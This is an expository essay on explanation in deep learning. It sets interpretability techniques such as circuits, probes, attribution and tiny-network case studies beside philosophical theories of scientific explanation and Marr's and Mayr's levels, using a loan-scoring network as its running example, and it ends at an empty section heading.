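# Explanation in deep learning: why several techniques are needed and what makes an explanation adequate

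## What there is to explain in a trained network

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, including chatbots, image recognition and much automated decision-making. It uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer finds by repeatedly correcting them against data. Nobody writes down the rules a network ends up following, so the people who build it have to work out afterwards how it operates and why it behaves as it does. Interpretability is the research field that attempts this. Its progress depends partly on tools and partly on the older philosophical question of what it takes to explain something.

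### Parameters and activations

Take a bank that uses a network to score loan applications, an example through which Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks what different people need to know about such a system. The network takes in an applicant's income, date of birth and home address, coded as numbers, and gives out a number for the risk the bank would run by lending. A very simple version would compute

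$$\text{risk} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the applicant. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, which set how strongly each number counts towards each result at the next stage, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear rule, such as the commonly used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and they are the same for every applicant. The intermediate numbers, $\sigma(W_1x + b_1)$, are its activations, which the network computes afresh for each applicant. Each position in that list is a neuron. Deep networks stack many such stages. Transformers, the design behind current language models, alternate stages of this kind with "attention" stages that carry information from one word to another.

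Training sets the parameters. An algorithm compares the network's scores for past borrowers with what those borrowers went on to do, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, as Zednik points out, but they do not typically decide the parameters' final values.

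Suppose the network gives one applicant a score of 0.794, a fairly high risk, and the bank refuses the loan because of that score.

### Why reading the parameters is not enough

The bank's engineers can print every parameter of the network and every activation that led to the 0.794. This is far more access than brain scientists have to a brain, but it is not enough to understand how the network works. Very small networks show this best, because size cannot be the only reason they are hard to understand.

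In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, where large language models have billions. One family in ARC's *AlgZoo* has a single job, to read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For a network with $d$ neurons and a sequence $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$, the whole computation is

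$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n ,$$

starting from $h_0=0$. The network updates its list of activations $h$ after each number, and the final list yields one score per position, the highest of which marks the answer. The three tables of weights hold $d^2+d+nd$ parameters between them.

The network with two neurons and two input numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC explained it completely. The difference between its two scores is always $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that change between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the coefficients differ in a direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, which leaves a thin sliver of inputs where the network errs. ARC used the size of that sliver to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close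 to the measured rate, and then wrote by hand a version of the network that makes no errors.

The next network up, with four neurons, three input numbers and 32 parameters, is the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands. ARC could not fully explain a network with sixteen neurons, ten input numbers and 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time. It found that five of the neurons keep track of running maxima (one holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the latest), but most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC could not derive the network's accuracy from these partial findings. Requiring an explanation to show how well a network performs from its structure is a demanding standard, and much research in the field aims at less, but this network is small enough for its parameters to fit on a page. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August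 talk on the same models, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret in full.

Complete information at one level does not supply the concepts needed at another, a difficulty that is older than deep learning. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which we would still have to find turbulence or temperature. In networks, parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of any one of them depends on many others. Zednik adds that the abstract properties a network has learned to represent often do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

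Individual neurons are also hard to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that neurons in ordinary transformers activate in unpredictable patterns that correspond to no human concept. A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One popular hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts in its activations than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

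Researchers have therefore turned to other units. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network, often spread over many neurons, that stands for some property of the input or task. In the bank's network, one might stand for unsteady income. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's strength must predict whether the property is present, and changing the feature must change the behaviour connected with that property. A circuit is a set of connected neurons, features or larger components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

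OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contains a circuit small enough to follow. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. OpenAI trained language models while forcing the vast majority of their weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then pruned away everything that a model did not need for choosing the closing mark. What remained does the job in four steps:

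1. It records single and double marks in two separate channels.
2. Two neurons convert this into one signal for "a quotation mark of some sort" and another for which sort.
3. An attention operation looks back past the intervening text, finds the opening mark and copies its type forward.
4. The model predicts the mark that matches.

The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. This is about the strongest evidence available for a circuit. But OpenAI deliberately made this model easy to interpret. It is far smaller than the leading models, and large parts of its computation remain uninterpreted.

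### Opaque to whom

An engineer who wants to repair the bank's network could use an account of this kind, but the refused applicant probably could not. People often call neural networks opaque, or "black boxes". Zednik adopts Humphreys's definition of opacity as a relation between a process and a person. A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys had computer simulations in mind and left the phrase fairly open. For Zednik, an element is relevant when the person can cite it to explain the output or another element. What counts as relevant can differ from one person to the next, much as a step in a mathematical proof may be part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to mention for another.

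Humphreys also defines a stronger notion: a process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could not know all its relevant elements. Humphreys argues that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. Zednik thinks this limit is a practical one that depends on time, money and computing power, and so expects better techniques to reduce it.

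At the bank, the relevant elements vary with the job:

- The teller who types in the application has to know that a date of birth goes in as year, month, day, and which output to pass on.
- The back-office employee has to know that 0.794 means a high risk.
- The applicant wants to know which facts about their life counted against them.
- A regulator needs to find out whether the network has come to associate foreign birth with risk, which might be unlawful discrimination.
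- The engineer needs the variables, whether single parameters or learned features, that lie between input and output, because those are what one would have to change.

A full list of parameters would help at most the last of these people. Some philosophers have denied that opacity prevents anyone except a system's developers from performing their role. Zednik replies that they overlook how many kinds of people deal with such systems. The examples support Zednik's view, although the teller's ignorance about date formats is a minor kind of opacity that a decent manual would remove.

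### What one may want explained

People also differ in how much of the network they want explained. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and there are at least four candidates for it in a trained network.

The smallest thing to explain is one output, the 0.794. A larger one is a behaviour that recurs over many inputs, such as a tendency to give higher scores to people from certain districts. The applicant usually asks about the single output and the regulator about the tendency, and an answer to one may not settle the other. For example, low income might fully account for this refusal while the network still treats some districts unfairly. Computer scientists often call the first kind of explanation "local" and the second "global". The distinction also appears in work on circuits, where Barez and colleagues separate two lines of research. In one, researchers trace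 how features combine to produce the model's response to a single query. In the other, they look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a capability, which they define by a collection of queries that exercise it.

A third thing to explain is the entire model, meaning everything it computes for any input it might receive. ARC tried to explain its miniature networks in this sense, whereas the quotation-mark circuit explains only one of its model's many behaviours.

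The fourth thing to explain is the outcome of training. Even if we know exactly what the bank's network does with addresses, we may still wonder why training on these past loans led to that behavior, when other parameter settings might have predicted repayment equally well. The explanation would have to include the data and the course of learning, which can't be seen in the finished parameters.

Explanations of the first three kinds hold for one fixed set of parameters. If the bank retrains its network on this year's loans, the mechanism may change even where the scores hardly change, and an old explanation may no longer be true of the new network.

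### The families of technique

Most existing techniques belong to one of six families, each of which leaves something out.

Behavioural tests run the network on chosen inputs and record its outputs. For example, an auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address and compare the scores.

Attribution takes one input and the network's output for it, and assigns each part of the input a number, its share of responsibility for the output. For the refused applicant, income might get a large share and date of birth a small one. For an image, the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the pixels.

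A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's recorded activations to predict a labeled property of the inputs that produced them, such as foreign birth. Its accuracy indicates whether one can read that property from the activations.

Researchers use feature and circuit analysis to describe a network's working parts from its parameters and activations. This often involves a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then test the description by altering or removing those parts and observing the effect on the output.

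Training-data attribution uses the trained network and its training data to estimate which training examples contributed most to a given output. For the output of 0.794, it would produce a list of earlier borrowers.

In self-explanation, a model gives an account of its behaviour in its own words. It may do so in answer to a question about that behaviour, or by writing out its reasoning as it works on a task. The bank could get such an account from a language model that did the scoring, but not from a scorer that outputs only a number.

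### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that the literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" in three incompatible ways. Some authors treat interpretability as the precondition of explainability, and for them interpretation mainly concerns how a model operates while explanation concerns why it gave a particular result. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse. Many surveys use the two words interchangeably. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, reverses the first group's usage, with explainability answering "how" the system made a decision and interpretability answering "why". Zhong proposes defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can make sense of something, and explainability as the capacity to build and communicate an account of it to someone else.

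These usages are conventions, so no argument will settle which is correct. In what follows, "interpretability" means the whole field, the study of what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do, including the work that others call explainable AI. "Mechanistic interpretability" is the part of the field that explains behaviour by the causal parts and steps inside the network. This makes the word "explainability" unnecessary. Several of these authors were trying to capture with it the difference between asking how and asking why. That difference is real, but it lies in the questions people ask about a network and doesn't depend on what the field is called.

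## What makes an account an explanation

Many true statements about a network explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the general point with a bird guidebook. The entry for a species may be accurate, but it does not explain how the species came to look or behave as it does. Nearly all philosophers who write about explanation distinguish it from description in this way, but they disagree about what the guidebook lacks.

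Justification gives reasons for thinking that a decision is right or a belief is true. The bank could justify refusing the applicant by showing that most people with a score of 0.794 fail to repay, but this would not explain why the network produced that score. Prediction is harder to separate from explanation, because in the theory that began the modern debate they are two uses of the same argument.

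### Derivation from laws

If you put a mercury thermometer quickly into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. From cases like this Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, drew a general pattern. An explanation is an argument from particular conditions $C_1,\dots,C_k$ (the tube is glass, the water is hot) and general laws $L_1,\dots,L_r$ (how glass and mercury expand) to a sentence $E$ that describes the thing to be explained:

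$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\;L_1,\dots,L_r\;\vdash\;E .$$

$E$ must follow logically from the premises, and must not follow if the laws are removed. The premises must be true and testable by observation. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, after *nomos*, the Greek word for law.

We can use the same argument to predict an event if we have the premises beforehand, or to explain it if we assemble them afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. "A tyre blew out" is therefore an incomplete explanation of a car accident, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

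The best-known counterexample involves a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the shadow has length $s = h/\tan\theta$. Deriving $s$ from $h$ explains the shadow's length. One can also derive $h = s\tan\theta$ from the same law and equally true premises, but the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height. A derivation can also fail to explain because its premises are irrelevant. All men who take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, so it follows that John Jones, who takes them, will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

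A trained network fits the deductive model very well. The premises are the applicant's data, the parameters, and the generalisation that a computer running this program returns the value that the formula gives. The output of 0.794 follows from these by arithmetic. One could dispute whether the generalisation is a law, since philosophers have never agreed on what makes something a law. If such a derivation were enough for an explanation, there would be nothing left to explain about single outputs once a company had published its parameters. The flagpole problem also applies. If the score falls steadily as income rises, one can work backwards from the score and the other entries to the applicant's income, but the score does not explain why the applicant earns so little.

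### Causes as what one could change

The usual diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. This only helps if we can say what a cause is without relying on laws again. In James Woodward's 2003 theory, explanations provide information that would be useful for manipulating and controlling things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* give a rough condition based on this theory. An event $S$ explains an event $D$ if both occurred, $D$ would not have occurred without $S$, and $S$ has some chance of going together with $D$ on other occasions. To test whether $D$ would have occurred without $S$, we imagine changing $S$ directly while leaving everything before it as it was. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on part of the shadow doesn't affect the pole.

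The condition applies only where there are no back-up causes, which are the standard difficulty for it. Suppose that one neuron in the bank's network raises the score for unsteady income, and that a second neuron does the same whenever the first is inactive. Deleting the first leaves the score at 0.794, even though that neuron had been raising it. The usual fix is to keep the second neuron inactive during the test, but this requires already knowing that it exists.

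Networks otherwise suit this theory very well. An engineer can change any input, activation or parameter, run the network again, and repeat the experiment easily. But the theory leaves open where to make the change, so a person who held no other theory could stop at the input. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case where that seems too early. CLIP is a model that learned to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Knowing that the label made the difference does not explain why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Researchers found the answer inside the model, in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This also let them predict how other labels would affect CLIP's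 classifications.

### Mechanisms

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts that matter to a behaviour and working out how they act together. Such parts and their actions form a mechanism. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit fits this definition closely, with its neurons and attention operation as the entities and its four steps as their organised activities.

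In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that this technical sense is what makes mechanistic interpretability "mechanistic". They also warn against looking for the one true way of dividing a network into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity, or ask how it works and describe the ion channels that open and close. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on the purpose.

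The familiar objection to explaining everything by tracing its parts comes from gases. When a mole of gas expands into a larger container, physicists explain its new pressure by quantities such as volume and temperature. No one could follow the $6\times10^{23}$ molecules through all their collisions, and even the more detailed statistical treatment relies on assumptions about how molecular speeds are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for Wesley Salmon's earlier theory, in which explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it. How far the problem also applies to Machamer, Darden and Craver's account depends on how broadly one uses the word "mechanism". Williams and colleagues concede that some philosophers accept causal explanations that do not describe mechanisms.

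A strict mechanist would have to reject these, along with explanations of some things people want to know about deep learning. For example, Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, includes networks' ability to handle new data among the things to be explained, and allows mathematical or statistical explanations. A mathematical account of that ability might not describe the working parts of any particular network. A mechanist would also have to tell the refused applicant that "your income was too low" explains nothing until someone finds the relevant circuit, which seems wrong.

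### Unification

Newton brought the motions of the planets and of falling bodies under the same laws, and many people would call that the best kind of explanation. Kitcher builds on such cases in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He holds that scientists explain by deriving many conclusions from a few patterns of argument that they use again and again. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them. One of its lines could be "Organisms with two copies of gene variant $A$ develop trait $P$", where $A$ and $P$ are the blanks. The best set of arguments yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. Its patterns must also strictly limit what can fill the blanks, since otherwise a single empty pattern would cover everything. An argument is explanatory if it belongs to this best set.

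Kitcher uses this to handle the flagpole case without first assuming anything about causes. We already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and stars by how they formed and what happened to them later. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new conclusions. If it replaced the first pattern, we would lose many conclusions, because many things cast no useful shadow.

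The argument works less well for planets. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to derive next year's positions from this year's, or this year's from next year's, with the same kind of premises in both directions. The two patterns are equally unified, but we ordinarily think only the earlier state explains the later one.

Unification is attractive for interpretability because it gives a reason to care whether a circuit found in one model turns up in others. But it gives odd results as the only test. Kitcher holds that we can appreciate the worth of explanations only as parts of a systematic picture, not one by one. On that view, a correct account of a quirk in a single model would hardly count as an explanation if the quirk shared no pattern with anything else, even if an engineer had used the account to remove it.

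### Answers to contrastive questions

A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that that was where the money was. It is a good answer to "why banks and not other places?", but the priest presumably meant "why rob, when you could earn an honest living?" Bas van Fraassen, in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*, made this kind of ambiguity central to explanation. As Kitcher sets it out, a why-question for van Fraassen has three components,

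$$\langle P, X, R\rangle .$$

$P$ is the topic, the thing that happened. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of possibilities of which only $P$ came true. $R$ is the relevance relation, the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives. If someone asks why an electrical conductor is bent, $R$ may be causal, so an answer must identify what bent it. In a power station, the question may instead be about the purpose of the bent shape.

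A contrastive explanation with a single alternative answers the question "why $P$ rather than $Q$?" The fact, $P$, is what happened, and the contrast case, $Q$, is something that did not happen, with which the person asking compares $P$. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Peter Lipton's condition, from a 1990 work, that a good answer must cite a cause of $P$ that has no counterpart in the history of not-$Q$, that is, in what led to $Q$ not happening.

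Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates this with a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years. If other countries had the same drought, it does not explain why India starved and they did not, though the government's failure to store food might. The refused applicant can ask similar questions. Suppose a colleague on the same low salary got a loan. Low income contributed to the refusal, but it cannot explain why the bank refused the applicant and not the colleague, whereas a difference in address might. Now suppose the applicant got a loan two years ago, while living at the same address and earning more. Income does explain the same refusal when it is compared with that earlier application.

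The fact and the contrast case need not exclude each other, since the bank could have lent to both colleagues. Lipton uses such cases against a rival account by David Lewis, in which explaining "why $P$ rather than $Q$" requires citing a cause of $P$ that would not have been a cause of $Q$, had $Q$ happened. If Smith and Jones both had untreated syphilis but only Smith developed paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause, then Smith's syphilis meets Lewis's condition, because it would not have caused paresis in Jones. But it does not explain why Smith developed paresis and Jones did not.

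Lipton's condition has its own gap, which matters for networks. "Why was I refused and not approved?" concerns only one application, so there is no second history in which to look for a missing cause. Lipton admits that the condition does not work smoothly in such cases and suggests also asking how things would have differed beforehand if the fact had not occurred. Ideally, Lipton says, we would compare an instance with itself in a world where things turned out otherwise, but nobody can do this with Smith. We can come fairly close with a network by altering the entries in the application and rerunning the network until the answer changes. Räz makes the request precise by asking which inputs lie nearest to this one, by some chosen measure of distance, and get the other decision. The choice of measure matters because a higher income and a different address might each have been enough to change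 the decision.

The main objection to van Fraassen is that nothing limits $R$. Kitcher, who developed the point with Salmon, shows that any truth can then explain any other. For example, if $R$ holds only between the truths "Paris is in France" and "the score was 0.794", then the fact that Paris is in France counts as the reason for the score. Van Fraassen can reply that current science determines which relations are acceptable, but this doesn't help in the many disputes where scientists agree a theory is true and disagree about whether it explains something.

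It is also doubtful that every explanation has a contrast case. Räz argues that "why did this person get this prediction?" is a reasonable request even though it states no alternative, and that such an open-ended question can still be answered when the model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with few variables. Psychologists would have to determine whether people usually have a contrast in mind when they ask.

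### The complete list of weights

Suppose the bank gives the applicant a file with every parameter of the network and every operation that led from the application to the 0.794. The file is accurate and complete, but nobody learns anything from it. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson observes that networks are completely transparent in this sense, and takes our feeling that there is more to know as a sign that we have other goals.

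The file meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation, if we grant the law about what computers do. It also technically fits the definition of a mechanism, with stored numbers as the entities and arithmetical operations as the activities. It even does fairly well as a unification, because one pattern of derivation gives every output of every network with the same design. Michael Friedman, whose work Kitcher was revising, wanted to reduce the number of facts that we have to accept without explanation, and a file with billions of unexplained parameters does very badly by that measure. Kitcher instead counts types of fact, and the parameters are all of one type. A defender of Kitcher could still reply that the file yields outputs one at a time, while a general conclusion such as "the model always closes a quotation with the matching mark" needs a different derivation.

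If someone traced every molecule of the gas during one expansion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the record would still omit a relevant fact: a vast number of other paths would have ended in the same pressure. Similarly, the bank's file does not show which of its numbers could have been different without affecting the refusal. Anybody with the file can find out by changing a number and recalculating, but the explanation would then come from these experiments, and ARC's unfinished work on its miniature networks shows that experiments may not be enough.

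In a closer example from Lipton, your car is belching black smoke and God gives you a complete deductive explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes it lists also make the car run normally, so removing one of them may stop the car from starting. You need to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, most of the bank's parameters are presumably used in approvals as well as refusals, and the file does not show which ones made the difference.

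The file enlightens nobody, but Hempel and Salmon thought that an explanation could be correct whether or not a given audience followed it. General relativity explains why starlight bends near the sun, even if some people cannot read its equations. A trained physicist, however, can learn from those equations why the light bends, whereas no amount of training would let anyone understand the refusal by reading billions of weights. The file seems to explain the 0.794 in a limited sense, since it shows how each number came from earlier ones, but it leaves almost every question people ask about the refusal unanswered.

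### The perfect predictor

Someone with an exact copy of the bank's network can predict every score correctly by running the copy first. Thompson quotes an old joke about models that merely reproduce their subject: the best model of a cat is another cat, or better still, the same cat.

The deductive theory has trouble with this case because the predictor can offer a valid argument. Identical networks give identical outputs for identical inputs; the copy gave 0.794; therefore the bank's network gives 0.794. The premises are true, and the first is at least as lawlike as the generalisation about computers. But the copy's output did not cause the bank's output. If the predictor tampered with the copy, the bank's score would not change. The two scores agree because the networks have the same parameters and received the same application. The predictor's argument leaves out which features of the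 parameters or the application lead to a high score.

The prediction also fails to count as an explanation under the other theories, for different reasons. The predictor has not described how any parts work together or cited any difference between a refusal and an approval. The predictor's argument also has the same form whatever the network does, so it reveals no pattern in the network's behaviour. If the predictor raises the income in the copy and sees the score fall, however, they learn something that also holds for the bank's network, and by Woodward's standard this is the beginning of an explanation. A perfect copy is therefore very useful for explaining, but predicting with it does not by itself explain anything.

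We can also explain some events that we could not have predicted. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted that a particular patient would. Still, when a patient does develop it, the untreated syphilis seems to explain why. Hempel and Oppenheim would call this explanation incomplete. That reply is less convincing where chance is involved, as when a language model picks its next word at random, weighted by each word's probability. If the model picks a word that had a 3% chance, there may be nothing more to find than why the word had that chance. Salmon held that we understand improbable results of a chance process just as well as probable ones.

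### Holding the theories together

The theories conflict mainly when someone treats one of them as the whole truth. Kitcher suggests combining them by treating van Fraassen's scheme as an account of what people ask and using another theory to determine which relations $R$ are genuine. Lipton's condition uses causes to determine this.

The quotation-mark circuit shows how the combination works. The model closed the text with a single mark rather than a double one because the text opened with a single mark, which is the difference between this case and one that ends in a double mark. Changing the opening mark and rerunning the model would test whether it is a cause. The circuit's four steps describe how the opening mark would determine the closing one. One can derive from these steps what the model will do with a new piece of text, as Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. If the step that finds an earlier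 item and copies its type also accounts for other behaviours, the explanation unifies them.

Kitcher thinks that our judgements about causes derive from the patterns by which we unify our beliefs, while defenders of causal theories think that the causes come first and that good explanations report them. For networks, the causal side looks stronger. A network computes its stages in a fixed order, and an engineer can check that changing any stage affects later stages but not earlier ones, without first deciding how best to systematise all our beliefs. Accepting several theories of explanation does not settle which techniques one needs. Räz, a pluralist about both explanation and interpretability, cautions that variety in one does not straightforwardly carry over to the other.

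## How a model works and why it acts

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, and the chatbot refuses. If we ask how it refused, we want to know the internal steps that led from the request to the refusal. If we ask why it refused, we could mean at least four things:

- What in the request triggered the refusal? If the chatbot would happily advertise either chemical alone, the answer is the combination.
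- What is the refusal for? It keeps people from making a toxic gas at home.
- How did training produce this behaviour? Perhaps the developer rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests, and it came to treat this one in the same way.
- What goal or reason lay behind it? Perhaps the model was trying to protect the reader, if models have goals at all.

In van Fraassen's terms, these questions have the same topic but different relevance relations. None of the answers shows whether the chatbot was right to refuse. If the advertisement was for a comedy sketch, the developer could accept all four answers and still think the refusal was a mistake.

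An old story, which Zednik retells but thinks is probably apocryphal, shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. A network learns to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The photographer took all the pictures of friendly tanks in sunshine and all the pictures of enemy tanks under cloud, and the network gets its answers right by detecting the weather. The army wants it to identify tanks, but clouds trigger the answer "enemy", and the choice of training photographs explains why.

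### Marr's three levels

Many attempts to separate "how" from "why" in AI start from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in his 1982 book *Vision* that researchers should study any information-processing system at three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain them with Marr's example of a supermarket cash register:

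- At the computational level, the register adds.
- At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some form, such as decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and follows a procedure that suits that form. With decimals, it can add the last digits first and carry to the next column.
- At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the procedure.

As *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) summarises Marr, a theory at the computational level should state the goal of the computation, why it is appropriate for the system, and the logic of the strategy for carrying it out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a cash register. A shop needs a machine that adds because addition meets our expectations of shopping. For example, customers expect the total to be the same whatever order the cashier scans the goods in, and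 addition meets this expectation because $a+b=b+a$.

Marr's other well-known example is bird flight. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use it in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* to distinguish why birds can fly from how they fly. They explain the why with aerodynamics and the lift that wings generate, and the how with feathers, muscles and bones. This "why" question is close to the question of what wings are for, but it also covers the principles that make them work. It does not cover what made a particular bird take off this morning.

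A formula alone does not show which level a theory belongs to. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It can define the best conclusion to draw from the evidence, or it can describe the steps someone takes to reach a conclusion. A person or a network might come very close to the best conclusion without applying the rule.

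### Who asks which question

Zednik turns Marr's levels into four questions about the bank's network. The "what" question asks for the function $f$ that takes the coded application, $s_{\text{in}}$, to the score, $s_{\text{out}}$. The "why" question is about the world that these numbers represent. It asks for the regularity $f'$ that connects people's actual incomes, ages and addresses with the actual risk of lending to them, and for evidence that $f$ follows $f'$. "How" asks for the steps in between,

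$$s_{\text{in}}\to s_1\to s_2\to\cdots\to s_n\to s_{\text{out}},$$

and "where" asks which physical components carry them out. To illustrate "how", Zednik imagines that the network has learned categories roughly like human character traits. It might combine several entries in an application into something like "foolhardy", and give a high score for that reason, although a bank employee would notice nothing unusual.

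Zednik then matches the questions to six roles, which Tomsett and colleagues had distinguished in 2018:

| Role | At the bank | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the application | What goes in, and what comes out? |
| Executor | The employee who decides on the loan | Why: what does the score mean for lending to this person? |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why: which facts about me counted? |
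| Data-subject | A past borrower whose records the bank used for training | Why: which facts about me does the system represent? |
| Examiner | The regulator | Why: does the score depend on foreign birth? |
| Creator | The engineers | How does the network reach the score, and where? |

On this view, many people who find a network opaque do not need to look inside it. They need to look outwards, at the environment in which the network learned or in which the bank uses it. Zednik finds a similar division in European data protection law, which may entitle applicants to know which factors led to a refusal but not how the system represents or calculates them. (Lawyers disagree about whether the law grants even this much.)

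The table gives only each role's usual question. Zednik assigns examiners the "why" question but later includes them among those who ask "how". A regulator who suspects that the network is inferring foreign birth from home addresses would have a reason to look inside it. Applicants may occasionally need to ask "where", because a country's privacy laws may apply only to data stored there.

The "why" in this framework covers too much. The applicant is asking about a trigger, while the executor wants to know what a score indicates about the world. Zednik also lets "the environment" mean either the one in which the network learned or the one in which people use it, and these can differ. Suppose the bank trained its network during a housing boom, when builders nearly always repaid, and a slump has since begun. The network still gives builders low risk scores. The boom explains where this behaviour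 came from, but the behaviour no longer serves the bank's purpose.

Zednik's "why" is also close to asking whether the output is correct. One of Zednik's answers for a network that reads handwritten digits is that it outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. That answer would be false if the network read a 7 as a 2, but we could still ask what in the image triggered the output.

### How biologists divide the question

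Biologists had to separate similar questions long before anyone asked them about neural networks. Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, observes that biologists who study how organisms function typically ask "how?", while those who study evolution ask "why?", which can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Mayr's example is a warbler that left New Hampshire for the south on the night of 25 August. Mayr lists four equally legitimate causes:

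- The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution and stays.
- Its body had become ready to migrate because the days had shortened past a certain point.
- A mass of cold air arrived that day.

Mayr calls the shortening days and the cold air proximate causes, which act on the individual bird. He calls the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic constitution ultimate causes, which have a history of natural selection behind them. He says many heated disputes could have been avoided if the opponents had realised that one was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. For example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The biologist Jacques Loeb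 objected that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any time, even when it is too young to live on land. This is good evidence about how the legs grow, but it does not show that the earlier writers were wrong about what legs are for.

Two years later, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of animal behaviour into four questions. Julian Huxley had already stated three of them, causation, survival value and evolution, and Tinbergen added ontogeny, the development of the individual animal (Verhulst and Bolhuis, 2010). The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a page on the study of machine behaviour, applies this approach to machines. Machines also have mechanisms that produce behaviour, they take in information from the environment as they develop, and their behaviour has consequences that make some machines more common than others.

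Tinbergen's scheme would class both the trigger of an output and the internal steps that follow as causation. Training corresponds fairly well to ontogeny, since it changes one network over time, but it also resembles natural selection in keeping whatever works. In evolution, keeping what works ties function to history, because warblers that flew south survived and had offspring that did the same. Training creates a similar tie, since it preserves behaviour that reduced the error on the training data. But engineers, unlike natural selection, have purposes, so "what is it for?" can have two answers for a network. In the tank story, sorting pictures by weather reduced the error, but the army wanted the network to detect tanks.

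According to Mayr, a migrating bird acts purposefully because it has a genetic program, and a programmed computer also acts purposefully, but natural selection does not. Many philosophers would require more than a program before explaining an action by the agent's reasons.

### Marr's levels and language models

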